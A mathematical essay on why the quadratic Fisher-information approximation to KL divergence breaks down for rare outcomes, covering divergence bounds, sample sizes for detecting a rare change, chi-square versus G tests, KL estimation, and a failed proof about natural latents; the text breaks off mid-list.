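The errors occur because the quadratic uses the Fisher information at one end of the change for the whole change. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) derives an exact formula for a softmax output layer that makes this visible. For a change of d in log-odds, let F(t) be the Fisher information after a fraction t of the change. Then

KL(new‖old) = d² ∫ t · F(t) dt

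with t running from 0 to 1. Reversing the path gives the same formula for KL(old‖new), with 1 − t in place of t. If F(t) kept its initial value throughout, both integrals would equal half of that value and the quadratic would be exact.

In the example, F(t) starts at 0.000001. Halfway along the path, F(t) and the output's probability are both only about 0.0001. At the end, F(t) is 0.0099. KL(new‖old) gives more weight to the later part of the path, where the Fisher information is largest, and KL(old‖new) gives more weight to the earlier part. The logit quadratic therefore misses KL(new‖old) by a larger factor than it misses KL(old‖new).

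In probability coordinates, the Fisher information is 1/(p(1−p)), which falls from a million to 101 as p rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01. This is a change by the same factor of 9,900, but in the opposite direction. The initial value is therefore far too high for most of a rise in p and far too low for most of a fall. In square-root coordinates, the Fisher information is 4 everywhere. Using these coordinates removes the largest source of error, but the resulting approximation is symmetric in P and Q, so it cannot match both KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) when the two divergences differ.

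### Fisher length and finite steps

Fisher information does give a distance that does not depend on coordinates. A very small change dp in a probability changes the log-odds by dp/(p(1−p)). Multiplying the square of that change by the Fisher information in log-odds, p(1−p), gives dp²/(p(1−p)), the same value as in probability coordinates. *f-Divergence* gives the corresponding rule for any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Adding the square roots of these quantities along a path gives its Fisher length, which is therefore the same in every coordinate system. If one outcome's probability goes from p to q while the others keep their relative proportions, the length is 2|arcsin √q − arcsin √p|. In the one-in-a-million example, this is 0.198.

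The conversion between coordinates works for each very small step because it uses the current value of p, but a finite quadratic step uses only the initial value. At the initial rate of conversion, a rise of 0.009999 in probability would correspond to a rise of 9,999 in log-odds, but the actual rise is 9.22. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) bounds the disagreement between equivalent updates in two coordinate systems by the error of this linear conversion. The error disappears only if one set of coordinates is a linear function of the other plus a constant, or if the steps become infinitely small. Natural-gradient steps therefore lead to different distributions in different coordinates, according to *Invariance Properties of the Natural Gradient in Overparametrised Systems* (2022).

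Treating the whole change as one straight step, with the initial Fisher information, gives a length of 10.0 in probabilities and 0.0092 in log-odds. A length of 10.0 is impossible, because no two distributions are more than π apart in Fisher length. The square-root step gives 0.198, which is correct to three digits because the step is a short chord of the true path's arc and the two have nearly the same length.

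Even the exact Fisher length does not determine KL. In the example, half its square is 0.0197 whether the output becomes more or less likely, but KL is 0.010 in one direction and 0.082 in the other.

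## Inequalities that hold when the quadratic approximation does not

Several inequalities bound KL divergence however far apart the two distributions are. They use the chi-square divergence χ², the squared Hellinger distance H² and the total variation TV, which is half the sum of absolute differences in probability. For KL(new‖old), the standard bounds are

2·TV² ≤ KL(new‖old) (Pinsker's inequality)

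−2 ln(1 − H²/2) ≤ KL(new‖old) (the Hellinger bound)

KL(new‖old) ≤ ln(1 + χ²) ≤ χ²

The table applies them to a nearly fair coin and to two changes in a rare outcome.

| | 0.5 to 0.55 | 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinsker | 0.00500 | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0002 |
| Hellinger | 0.00251 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0099 |
| Exact KL(new‖old) | 0.00501 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.0822 |
| ln(1 + χ²) | 0.00995 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.6 |
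| χ² | 0.01000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 |

For the coin, Pinsker's inequality is almost exact and the others are off by a factor of about two. For the rare outcome that doubles, Pinsker's bound is almost 200,000 times too small, while the others are within a factor of three. For the rise to 0.01, all the bounds hold, but none is close to the actual divergence.

### Pinsker's inequality

To prove Pinsker's inequality, *f-Divergence* first reduces it to two outcomes. Merging all the outcomes that became likelier into one, and all the rest into another, leaves the total variation unchanged and cannot increase KL. The result is a coin whose probability of heads rises from p to q, where q − p is the total variation. For a coin,

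KL(new‖old) = ∫ (q − t) / (t(1 − t)) dt

with t running from p to q. The factor 1/(t(1 − t)) is the coin's Fisher information, which is never below 4, its value for a fair coin. Replacing it with 4 gives 2(q − p)². The same steps work for KL(old‖new), with t − p in place of q − t.

Near a rare outcome, the Fisher information is far above 4. It stays above 101 as the outcome's probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01. If the probability doubles from a small value z, Pinsker's bound is 2z², but the exact divergence is proportional to z, so the ratio of the bound to the divergence approaches zero as z shrinks.

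According to Sason and Verdú's *f-Divergence Inequalities* (2015), Pinsker never published the inequality named after him. Combining two of his bounds gives a version with a constant 204 times smaller, and Csiszár, Kullback and Kemperman later proved the sharp version. Pinsker's inequality converts a limit on KL into a limit on how much probability has moved, and policy-improvement bounds in reinforcement learning use it this way.

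Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL divergence, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in total variation and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence. However, if every old probability is at least m, then KL(new‖old) is at most 4·TV²/m, a result that Sason and Verdú credit to Csiszár and Talata. When m is one in a million, this bound is 400 nats for the rise to 0.01.

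### Hellinger and chi-square bounds

The Hellinger and chi-square bounds both follow from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. KL(new‖old) is the average of ln u under Q, where u = Q/P. The average of u under Q is Σ Q²/P = 1 + χ², so KL(new‖old) is at most ln(1 + χ²). *Two-Moment Inequalities for Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information* (2017) gives this argument in one line.

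The Hellinger bound follows from writing KL(new‖old) as −2 times the average of ln √(P/Q) under Q. By Jensen's inequality, this is at least −2 ln Σ √(PQ). The sum Σ √(PQ), called the Bhattacharyya coefficient, equals 1 − H²/2. Because the sum is symmetric in P and Q, the bound also holds for KL(old‖new).

van Erven and Harremoës derive both bounds from the Rényi divergence, a family with an adjustable order α:

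D_α = ln(Σ Q^α P^(1−α)) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence D_α(new‖old) never decreases as α increases. It equals the Hellinger bound at α = ½, tends to KL(new‖old) as α approaches 1, and equals ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2.

For small changes, the Hellinger bound, H², is about half of KL, because the square-root quadratic approximation is 2H². But the bound is much tighter than Pinsker's inequality for rare outcomes. When an outcome becomes u times likelier, its contribution to H² grows like u and its contribution to KL(new‖old) grows like u ln u, so the bound is too small by only a logarithmic factor. The bound is even closer to KL(old‖new), because the outcome's contribution there also grows like u. In the example of the rise to 0.01, the bound is 0.00985 and KL(old‖new) is 0.01004.

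The chi-square bound is poor for the same rise because a single outcome dominates the average of u under Q, contributing 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. The bound takes the logarithm of the whole average, which is 4.6, while the exact divergence multiplies the logarithm of 10,000, which is 9.2, by 0.01. To bound KL(old‖new), the chi-square divergence must have Q in the denominator instead of P. The resulting bound is 0.01005, only 0.1% above the exact value.

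The probability quadratic, χ²/2, is not an upper bound. An outcome that almost disappears contributes its whole old probability to KL(new‖old) but only half of it to the quadratic. Sason and Verdú show that, for this reason, no constant below 1 can multiply χ² in a bound for all pairs of distributions. They also prove that adding half the total variation is enough:

KL(new‖old) ≤ χ²/2 + TV/2

When the output's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.000001, this bound gives 0.01005, close to the exact value of 0.01004. When the probability rises from 0.000001 to 0.01, the bound gives 50, which is of little use.

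### When every ratio lies between fixed limits

If u stays between known limits, χ² bounds KL from both sides. Sason and Verdú compare the two term by term, using the function

g(u) = (u ln u − u + 1) / (u − 1)²

This function decreases as u increases, so KL(new‖old) is at least g(u_max)·χ² and at most g(u_min)·χ², where u_max and u_min are the limits. If every probability at most doubles and at most halves, then

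0.386 χ² ≤ KL(new‖old) ≤ 0.614 χ²

0.307 χ² ≤ KL(old‖new) ≤ 0.773 χ²

The second line comes from the same comparison, but with u − 1 − ln u in the numerator. The quadratic approximation is χ²/2, so KL(new‖old) is between 77% and 123% of it, and KL(old‖new) is between 61% and 155%. An older bound, which Sason and Verdú improve on, gives the looser constants 0.25 and 1 for KL(new‖old). *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) derives similar bounds for other divergences from the second derivative of the function that defines each one.

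These constants are the best possible. Sason and Verdú prove this by taking an outcome with a tiny probability, multiplying that probability by a fixed factor and letting the starting value shrink to zero. The example of an outcome whose probability doubles from an ever smaller start uses the same construction, so it is the worst case for ratios up to 2.

With wider limits, the range between the constants grows. For ratios between 1/100 and 100, it is 0.037 to 0.963. The squared Hellinger distance is then a better basis for an upper bound:

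KL(new‖old) ≤ H² · (u_max ln u_max − u_max + 1) / (√u_max − 1)²

The multiplier grows only about as fast as ln u_max, from 8.4 when the limit is 10,000 to about 17.5 when it is 100 million. In the rise to 0.01, the largest ratio is 10,000, so the upper bound is 0.0823. The lower bound from χ² with the same limit is 0.0821. Together they determine KL(new‖old) to within 0.3%, although ln(1 + χ²) alone is 56 times too large. The two bounds are this close because the outcome with the largest ratio contributes almost all of the divergence. If that outcome contributed little, they would be much further apart.

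A limit on the logits also limits the ratios between new and old probabilities. *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* (2026) uses this to show that both directions of KL and the squared Hellinger distance, H², are equivalent up to constants. If all logits lie between −5 and 5, a probability can change by a factor of up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, but KL(new‖old) is at most about 19 times H².

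### Exact integrals and self-concordance

The integral of Fisher information along a path, given earlier for two outcomes, extends to a softmax over any number of tokens. Let d_j be the change in token j's logit, and let V(t) be the variance of these changes under the softmax distribution after a fraction t of the change. Then

KL(old‖new) = ∫ (1 − t) V(t) dt

KL(new‖old) = ∫ t V(t) dt

with t running from 0 to 1. Agliari, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Guerra Interpolation and Optimal Transport*, prove these formulas for exponential families, a class that includes the softmax, as part of a study of models of magnets. V(t) is the Fisher information in the direction of the change, multiplied by the squared length of the change. Each divergence is therefore half of a weighted average of this quantity along the path. The sum of the two is the plain integral of V(t), an identity that *All in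 the Exponential Family* (2020) uses to study estimates in machine learning.

The formulas come from the function K(t) = ln Σ exp(z_j + t·d_j). Its first derivative is the mean of the logit changes and its second is V(t). The exact formula given earlier for KL(old‖new) becomes K(1) − K(0) − K′(0), which is the height of K at t = 1 above its tangent line at t = 0. By Taylor's theorem, this height equals the integral above. Sao labels the same expression KL(new‖old), but that divergence uses the tangent at t = 1.

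Bounding KL now only requires a bound on how quickly V(t) can change. Its derivative is the average cubed deviation of the logit changes from their mean. No deviation exceeds R, the difference between the largest and smallest logit changes, so the derivative is at most R·V(t) in size. V(t) therefore lies between V(0)e^(−Rt) and V(0)e^(Rt). Putting these limits into the integral gives the bounds that Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, proves for a model's attention probabilities:

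V(0) · (e^(−R) − 1 + R)/R² ≤ KL(old‖new) ≤ V(0) · (e^R − 1 − R)/R²

The quadratic approximation in the logits is V(0)/2. When R = 0.1, both bounds are within 3.5% of this value. When R = 1, the lower bound is 74% of it and the upper bound is 144%. Neither bound contains a minimum probability, so they don't get worse when a token is rare.

When the token's probability rises from 10⁻⁶ to 0.01, R is 9.22. The upper bound for KL(old‖new) is 0.0101, within 1% of the exact value, although the logit quadratic is far too small. The upper bound for KL(new‖old) is 0.0830, about 1% too high. Both bounds are accurate because the variance grows almost exponentially while the token remains rare. The lower bound for KL(old‖new) is only 0.000008 because it also has to hold if the variance shrinks exponentially.

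A bound on the third derivative in terms of the second is a form of self-concordance, a property from the theory of Newton's method. The original definition bounds the third derivative by the second derivative raised to the power 3/2, a condition that the logistic regression loss does not satisfy. Bach (2009), in *Self-concordant analysis for logistic regression*, replaced this with a bound proportional to the second derivative. Earlier analyses needed a positive lower bound on the curvature of the loss, which becomes tiny when the model can make very confident predictions. Bach's results don't need one, because their error is proportional to the curvature at the starting point. The cubic error bound in *TeamTR* is not proportional to that curvature.

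For more than two classes, *Improved Regret Bounds of (Multinomial) Logistic Bandits via Regret-to-Confidence-Set Conversion* (2023) uses √6 times the Euclidean length of the logit change in place of R. Because R is at most √2 times that length, the bounds with R are tighter.

Two simpler bounds need only the logit changes, not the probabilities. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) proves that KL is at most half the square of the largest change, and *How Wrong Can a Good Predictor Be?* (2026) proves that it is at most R. For the rise to 0.01, these bounds are 42.5 and 9.2 nats. The second bound is useful mainly for very large changes, because it grows linearly rather than quadratically.

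### Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

Some authors, including Sason and Verdú, omit the factors of one half. P and Q are each at most twice M for every outcome, so every log-ratio is at most ln 2, and so is JS. It reaches ln 2 when the two distributions share no outcomes. JS is also at most ln 2 times the total variation, so unlike KL, it is always small when little probability has moved.

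The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. KL can violate this badly, as it does for three coins A, B and C with heads probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

| | A to B | B to C | Sum | A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.511 | 0.144 | 0.655 | 1.614 |
| JS | 0.102 | 0.022 | 0.124 | 0.193 |
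| √JS | 0.319 | 0.150 | 0.469 | 0.440 |

JS also fails the triangle inequality, so the square root is necessary. *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves the inequality for √JS. The proof uses calculus to show that it holds for each outcome's contribution, then combines the outcomes with Minkowski's inequality, the triangle inequality for ordinary lengths. The result also depends on which average is used. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) replaces M with a normalized geometric mean and gives three coins for which the square root of the new divergence violates the triangle inequality.

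The triangle inequality lets a proof chain approximations, and a repaired version of the failed theorem about latent variables uses JS. KL satisfies a weaker inequality when logits are bounded. *Matching Rates and Optimal Allocation for Federated Probe-Logit Distillation* proves that KL from A to C is at most a constant times the sum of KL from A to B and KL from B to C. The constant depends on the logit limit, and each further link in a chain multiplies the bound by it again.

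A drawback of JS is that it hardly depends on how rare an outcome was before the change. If an output's probability rises to 0.01, JS is about 0.0035 whether the probability started at one in a million, one in a billion or zero. KL(new‖old) in these three cases is 0.082, 0.151 and infinite, so a small JS doesn't limit how large KL can be unless the probability ratios are bounded. JS also doesn't add up over independent observations, since it can never exceed ln 2, and unlike KL, it doesn't measure the extra message length from using one distribution's code for messages from the other.

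### Which bound to use

The chi-square bounds on KL are tight on both sides when all probability ratios are close to 1, or at least between limits such as ½ and 2. If the only known limit on the ratios is large, the Hellinger distance with its logarithmic multiplier gives a better upper bound on KL(new‖old). For a softmax model with known logit changes, the self-concordance bounds can be calculated without computing the new probabilities.

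When nothing limits the probability ratios, the Hellinger bound is the safer lower bound for rare outcomes. Pinsker's inequality is preferable when only the total variation is known, or when the change is mostly among common outcomes. For an upper bound, ln(1 + χ²) is always at least as good as χ², though it may still be far too large. Both upper bounds require the denominator in χ² to be the old distribution for KL(new‖old) and the new one for KL(old‖new).

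When the supports differ, KL is infinite in at least one direction, but total variation, Hellinger distance and JS remain finite. For example, JS between a fair coin and a two-headed coin is 0.216 nats.

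## Detecting a change in a rare outcome from samples

KL divergence determines roughly how many samples it takes to detect a change in a system's behaviour. For common outcomes, the quadratic approximation works well. The number of heads in n flips of a fair coin varies by about √n/2, so n flips can reveal a change in probability of order 1/√n. As n grows, this detectable change shrinks relative to the old probability of one half, so the relative error of the quadratic goes to zero.

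An outcome with probability λ/n, however, occurs λ times on average in n samples. To be detectable from those samples, a change has to multiply the outcome's probability by some factor u that doesn't approach 1 as n grows. The old probability and the change both shrink like 1/n, as in the doubling example, so the quadratic approximation doesn't get more accurate with more samples.

### Poisson counts

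When n is large, the number of occurrences almost exactly follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. *Entropy and the Law of Small Numbers* (Kontoyiannis, Harremoës and Johnson, 2005) bounds the KL divergence between the true distribution of the count and this Poisson distribution. For independent samples, the bound is λ²/(n(n−λ)), which is about 10⁻¹⁰ when n is 33,000 and λ is 0.33.

A normal distribution with the same mean and variance is a much worse substitute. The probability that a Poisson count with mean 1 is at least 10 is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, but under the normal distribution it is about 10⁻¹⁹.

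As n grows with λ and u fixed, the divergence for all n samples together also has a limit:

n · KL(new‖old) → λ(u ln u − u + 1)

n · quadratic → λ(u − 1)²/2

The first limit is the KL divergence between Poisson distributions with means uλ and λ. *Information Divergence is more χ²-distributed than the χ²-statistics* (Harremoës and Tusnády, 2012) gives an equivalent form and uses a standard tail bound: if u is above 1, a Poisson count with mean λ reaches uλ or more with probability at most exp(−λ(u ln u − u + 1)). For a mean of 1 and a count of 10, the bound is 8 × 10⁻⁷ and the true probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the divergence in the exponent with its quadratic approximation gives 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁸, which is far below the true probability and so isn't an upper bound.

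### Stein's lemma and the number of samples

Suppose a tester looks at n samples and decides whether they came from the old distribution or the new one. The tester can raise a false alarm, by mistaking old behaviour for new, or miss a real change. Stein's lemma, as Lungu and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite-sample expansions for the optimal error probability in asymmetric binary hypothesis testing*, state it, fixes the chance of a miss at any level between 0 and 1. The lowest achievable chance of a false alarm then falls roughly like

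exp(−n · KL(new‖old))

KL(new‖old) averages the log-likelihood ratio over the new distribution because a false alarm happens when the old system produces samples that look typical of the new one. Together, n typical samples from the new distribution are about exp(n · KL(new‖old)) times less probable under the old distribution than under the new one.

Suppose a behaviour rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. KL(new‖old) is then 0.000140 nats per sample. For a false-alarm chance of 1%, the number of samples times this divergence must reach ln 100, or 4.6, which takes about 33,000 samples. The quadratic approximation gives 0.000405 nats per sample, which would put the requirement at about 11,000 samples.

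Both numbers are estimates from the exponent, not exact test sizes. The exact error rates are easy to calculate from the Poisson distribution for a test that raises an alarm once the behaviour has occurred some minimum number of times:

| Samples | Occurrences for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 2 | 0.6% | 70% |
| 33,000 | 3 | 0.5% | 36% |
| 33,000 | 1 | 28% | 4% |
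| 78,000 | 4 | 0.8% | 5% |

With the 11,000 samples calculated from the quadratic approximation, a test that keeps false alarms below 1% misses the change 70% of the time. With the 33,000 calculated from the exact exponent, the test detects the change more than half the time. Missing only 5% of real changes requires about 78,000 samples.

Stein's lemma doesn't show this last difference because the allowed miss rate doesn't affect the exponent. The miss rate affects a correction proportional to √n, which Lungu and Kontoyiannis trace to Strassen. For a 5% miss rate at 33,000 samples, the correction is about 6.9 nats, more than the 4.6 nats in the exponent itself. Lungu and Kontoyiannis show that the exponent alone can be very inaccurate even without rare outcomes. In their example, 50 flips are used to tell a coin with heads probability 0.6 from one with heads probability 0.25. The exponent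 alone gives a false-alarm chance of about one in a million, but the lowest achievable chance rises from 0.1% to 9.8% as the allowed miss rate falls from 1.6% to 0.006%.

If both errors matter equally, the required number of samples is of order ln(1/ε)/H², where ε is the largest error rate allowed in either direction and H² is the squared Hellinger distance. In the example, with ε at 1%, this gives about 98,000 samples, while an exact test that raises an alarm at five occurrences needs about 116,000.

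When an outcome's probability falls, the quadratic approximation overestimates the number of samples needed to detect the change, rather than underestimating it as it does for a rise. Suppose a behaviour that used to occur once in 10,000 samples on average stops entirely. The old system has a chance of (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ of producing no occurrences in n samples, which is exactly exp(−n · KL(new‖old)). This chance falls to 1% at about 46,000 samples. The quadratic approximation is about half the exact divergence here, so it gives about 92,000.

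### Pearson's chi-square and the G test

Statisticians usually test for a change without specifying the new distribution in advance. They compare the observed count O of each outcome with the count E that the old distribution leads them to expect. Two common statistics are

Pearson's chi-square = Σ (O − E)²/E

G = 2 Σ O ln(O/E)

G is 2n times KL(observed‖expected), with the observed frequencies in place of the new distribution. Pearson's statistic is 2n times the quadratic approximation of the same divergence. *Combinatorial Information Theory* derives Pearson's statistic from KL this way and warns that it is "highly (and erroneously) sensitive to the occurrence of unlikely events".

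If nothing has changed and the expected counts are large, both statistics nearly follow the chi-square distribution, which describes a sum of squared standard normal variables. The tester uses that distribution to convert each statistic into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing has changed. When expected counts are small, the two tests can give very different p-values. In the example with 33,000 samples, the expected count of the rare outcome under the old behaviour is only 0.33.

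| Occurrences | Pearson p-value | G p-value | Exact probability of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.0037 | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| 3 | 0.000003 | 0.0049 | 0.0047 |

Three occurrences are surprising, at odds of about 1 in 200, but Pearson's test makes them look like a 1 in 300,000 event.

G does well here partly because of a property that Harremoës and Tusnády prove for Poisson counts. They take the square root of G, with a minus sign for counts below the mean, and treat it as a standard normal variable. For a count above the mean, the upper-tail probability always lies between the true chances of exceeding the count and of at least reaching it, however small the mean is. For three occurrences, the normal tail is 0.0025, and the true chances are 0.0004 and 0.0047.

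Earlier work shows that, at very small significance levels, G needs far fewer samples than Pearson's statistic to achieve the same power. For small departures and ordinary significance levels, the two statistics are equally efficient, as their second-order agreement would suggest.

Text contains many rare events because most words in a vocabulary seldom occur. In *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, Dunning argued that language researchers had often assumed normality without justification, and recommended likelihood-ratio tests such as the G-test. Harremoës and Tusnády take from Dunning's paper the rule of thumb that the G-test is preferable whenever an outcome occurs more than twice as often as expected. If a rare outcome occurs exactly twice as often as expected and all other outcomes are merged into one, Pearson's statistic is about 30% larger than the G statistic.

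G isn't always more accurate than Pearson's statistic, though. If a fair coin lands heads 9 times in 11 flips, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.065, while Pearson's test gives 0.035 and G gives 0.028. Harremoës and Tusnády also note that when the tester estimates parameters from the same data, G may approach the chi-square distribution more slowly than Pearson's statistic.

### The rule of five

Textbooks often warn against Pearson's test when any expected count is below 5. The warning comes largely from Cochran's *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit* (1952) and a second paper of his from 1954, although the rule had a few precursors. *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) points out that his version was more permissive than the one textbooks usually repeat. In a table with more than one degree of freedom, he allowed expected counts as low as 1 if no more than about a fifth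 of the cells fell below 5. He gave no basis for the rule, but he did define an acceptable approximation. The exact p-value had to be between 0.04 and 0.06 when the chi-square distribution gave 0.05, and between 0.007 and 0.015 when it gave 0.01.

Cochran's rule still works surprisingly well. Kroonenberg and Verbeek calculated exact probabilities at the 5% level for 1.3 million tables that satisfy it. Cochran's limits held well for 2×4, 2×5 and 3×3 tables, but 2×3 tables needed a wider range of 0.03 to 0.07. Cochran didn't intend the rule for 2×2 tables, where the smallest expected count must be at least 15 even for the wider range. In their example of a table that breaks the rule, with 12 patients and three treatment options, Pearson's test gives a p-value of 0.0498 and the exact test gives 0.12.

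The rule doesn't guarantee that very small p-values are accurate. It keeps chance fluctuations small enough for the test to work near the 5% and 1% levels, but a real change can still move a count far from its expected value. If the expected count is 5 and the observed count is 20, the exact probability of a count at least that high is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. The G-test gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁷, but Pearson's test gives 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is about 17,000 times too small.

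The rule also requires more data than necessary for rare behaviours. A behaviour with probability 1 in 100,000 reaches an expected count of 5 only after 500,000 samples. If its probability rose tenfold, that many samples would contain about 50 occurrences, and a tester using exact Poisson probabilities could have detected the rise with fewer than 100,000 samples.

### Estimating divergence when the outcome never appears

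These calculations assume that the tester knows the old probability. If the tester has to estimate it, the old system's samples may not contain the outcome. A 1-in-100,000 behaviour has a 72% chance of never appearing in 33,000 samples from the old system. If it is also absent from the new samples, it adds nothing to a divergence estimate based on observed frequencies. If it appears only in the new samples, that estimate of KL(new‖old) is infinite.

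A common way to handle zero counts is to add a constant to every count from the old distribution. Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation of KL Divergence*, analyse constants between 2/3 and 5/4. Suppose the rare outcome occurs three times in 33,000 samples from the new distribution and never in 33,000 samples from the old. If all other outcomes are grouped into one, the estimate is between 0.000027 and 0.000066 nats, depending on the constant, while the true value is 0.000140.

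Estimating Fisher information from samples has the same problem. For the log-odds of a 1-in-100,000 outcome, the Fisher information is about 10⁻⁵, and almost all of it comes from the rare samples in which the outcome occurs. Ten thousand samples have a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the estimate (the average squared score) is 10⁻¹⁰, or 100,000 times too small. A single occurrence raises it to 10⁻⁴, ten times too large. Per-token KL estimators in fine-tuning also average over samples, so they can miss a change in the probability of a token that is never sampled.

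Changing the estimator doesn't solve this problem in general. Bu and colleagues prove that without a limit on the probability ratios, every estimator of KL divergence has an infinite worst-case mean squared error, regardless of the number of samples. Their paper is mainly about distributions whose number of outcomes grows with the sample size, but this result holds even for two outcomes.

*Estimation of KL Divergence* (Bu, 2016) proves that the error in estimating KL divergence from samples can be arbitrarily large, by constructing two old distributions that the samples can't reliably tell apart. Suppose the new distribution gives an outcome probability one half, and the old one gives it either 10⁻¹² or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. A million old samples will probably contain no occurrences in either case, since even the larger probability gives only a 22% chance of at least one. But KL(new‖old) is 13.1 nats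 in the first case and 6.9 in the second, so any estimate from samples with no occurrences must be off by at least 3.1 nats in one of them. Replacing 10⁻¹² with smaller and smaller probabilities increases this error without limit.

The theorem shows that no single sample size is enough for all pairs of distributions, so a small estimate from samples can't by itself rule out a large divergence. Estimation can still work for a fixed pair with finite KL, because enough samples eventually reveal every outcome that matters.

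KL can be estimated reliably if there is a limit, u, on how many times likelier any outcome can become. With k outcomes, adding a constant to the counts works once the number of old samples is much larger than k·u. The best estimator reduces this requirement by a factor of about ln k. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2016), in *Minimax Rate-Optimal Estimation of Divergences between Discrete Distributions*, independently reached the same conclusions and extended them to other divergences. The quadratic, chi-square, is harder to estimate from samples than KL. The number of old samples it requires grows with the larger of k·u²/ln k and u³. Raising the limit from 10 to 100 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 10 for KL and by between 100 and 1,000 for chi-square. The squared Hellinger distance needs no such limit, because the exact old probability of an outcome too rare to appear in the old samples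 has almost no effect on the distance.

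## A proof that failed: resampling natural latents

Proofs in information theory sometimes replace KL divergence with its quadratic approximation, which is much easier to work with. Huang and Zheng built a general method, linear information coupling, on this replacement. They argue that many problems about communication networks are hard because KL divergence gives no notion of angle or straight-line distance between distributions. They consider distributions of the form P + εJ with small ε, for which KL divergence is approximately half a squared length and such problems become linear algebra.

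Huang and Zheng's simplest example is a noisy channel with input X and output Y, where the sender's message U affects the input. The mutual information I(U;X) is the average KL divergence between the distribution of X given the message and its overall distribution. They limit I(U;X) to a small amount, ½ε², and ask what fraction of that information can reach the output. Under the quadratic approximation, the highest achievable fraction is σ², where σ is the second-largest singular value of a matrix built from the channel and the input and output probabilities.

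This is correct if all the other probabilities, including those of the messages, stay fixed while ε shrinks. Huang and Zheng infer from the limit on I(U;X) that every message changes the input distribution only slightly. But the limit applies to an average over messages, so a rare message can still change the distribution a lot. Suppose the input is a fair bit, and the channel always transmits a 0 correctly but turns a 1 into a 0 half the time. Then σ² is 1/3. But if a rare message forces the input to be 0, the surviving fraction is close to ln(4/3)/ln 2, or 0.415, no matter how rare the message is. Two equally likely messages, which Huang and Zheng suggest using for simplicity, avoid the problem.

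A proof about latent variables failed in 2025 because of a similar construction, in which a variable is informative with small probability and constant otherwise.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain observed data. Two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one model's latent variables are guaranteed to be a function of the other's, so that we can translate between them. Their answer uses natural latents, which are latent variables that satisfy two conditions.

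A reader's comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025) illustrates the mediation and redundancy conditions with an example. Let X₁ be whether a mirror is foggy, X₂ whether a person has goosebumps, and Λ the temperature. Mediation requires X₁ and X₂ to be independent once the temperature is known. Redundancy requires each alone to give as much information about the temperature as both together. The example therefore works only if mirrors fog at roughly the same temperatures that cause goosebumps.

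In practice the conditions hold only approximately. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* measures each error as the KL divergence between the full joint distribution and a version that satisfies the condition exactly. For redundancy, the exact version keeps the distribution of X = (X₁, X₂) but makes Λ depend on only one of the two:

ε₁ = KL(P[X,Λ] ‖ P[X]·P[Λ|X₁])

ε₂ = KL(P[X,Λ] ‖ P[X]·P[Λ|X₂])

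ε₁ is the information that X₂ adds about Λ when X₁ is already known, and ε₂ is the information that X₁ adds about Λ when X₂ is already known. Here, the probability ratio u is an outcome's probability in the exact version divided by its probability in the full joint distribution.

The temperature is a *stochastic* natural latent, because neither the mirror nor the skin determines it exactly. Each observable determines a *deterministic* natural latent, at least approximately. An example could be whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog over. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with comparable errors. In April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof, and in August they published one themselves. Their proof relied on a separate result about resampling.

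### The resampling claim

Resampling leaves X₁ and X₂ alone and replaces Λ with a new variable Λ′, drawn from the distribution of Λ given X₂. In the example, someone would look only at the goosebumps and pick a temperature at random from the distribution of temperatures given those goosebumps. Once X₂ is known, X₁ adds no information about Λ′, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (johnswentworth and Lorell, 2025) claimed that if ε₁ and ε₂ are both at most ε, then the other error, the information that X₂ adds about Λ′ beyond X₁, is at most 9ε.

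The proof first scales all the errors down. It defines a variable Γ that equals Λ with probability p and otherwise takes a constant value C, which Λ never takes. Seeing C reveals nothing about X, so the terms for C contribute zero to the divergences, and every other term gains a factor of p. Each redundancy error is therefore multiplied by exactly p, both before and after resampling. If any distribution violated the factor-of-9 bound, another would violate it with arbitrarily small errors, so it would be enough to prove the bound for small errors.

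The second step replaces KL with 2H², where H² is the squared Hellinger distance. Because KL is always at least H², a very small KL means the square roots of the two sets of probabilities are close together. Since KL is also smooth when all probabilities are positive, Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the second-order approximation was valid.

The last step is Euclidean geometry. H² is the squared straight-line distance between two vectors of square-root probabilities, so its square root satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof follows a path through four distributions of the latent:

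1. its distribution given X₂
2. its distribution given both observables
3. its distribution given X₁
4. the distribution of the resampled latent given X₁

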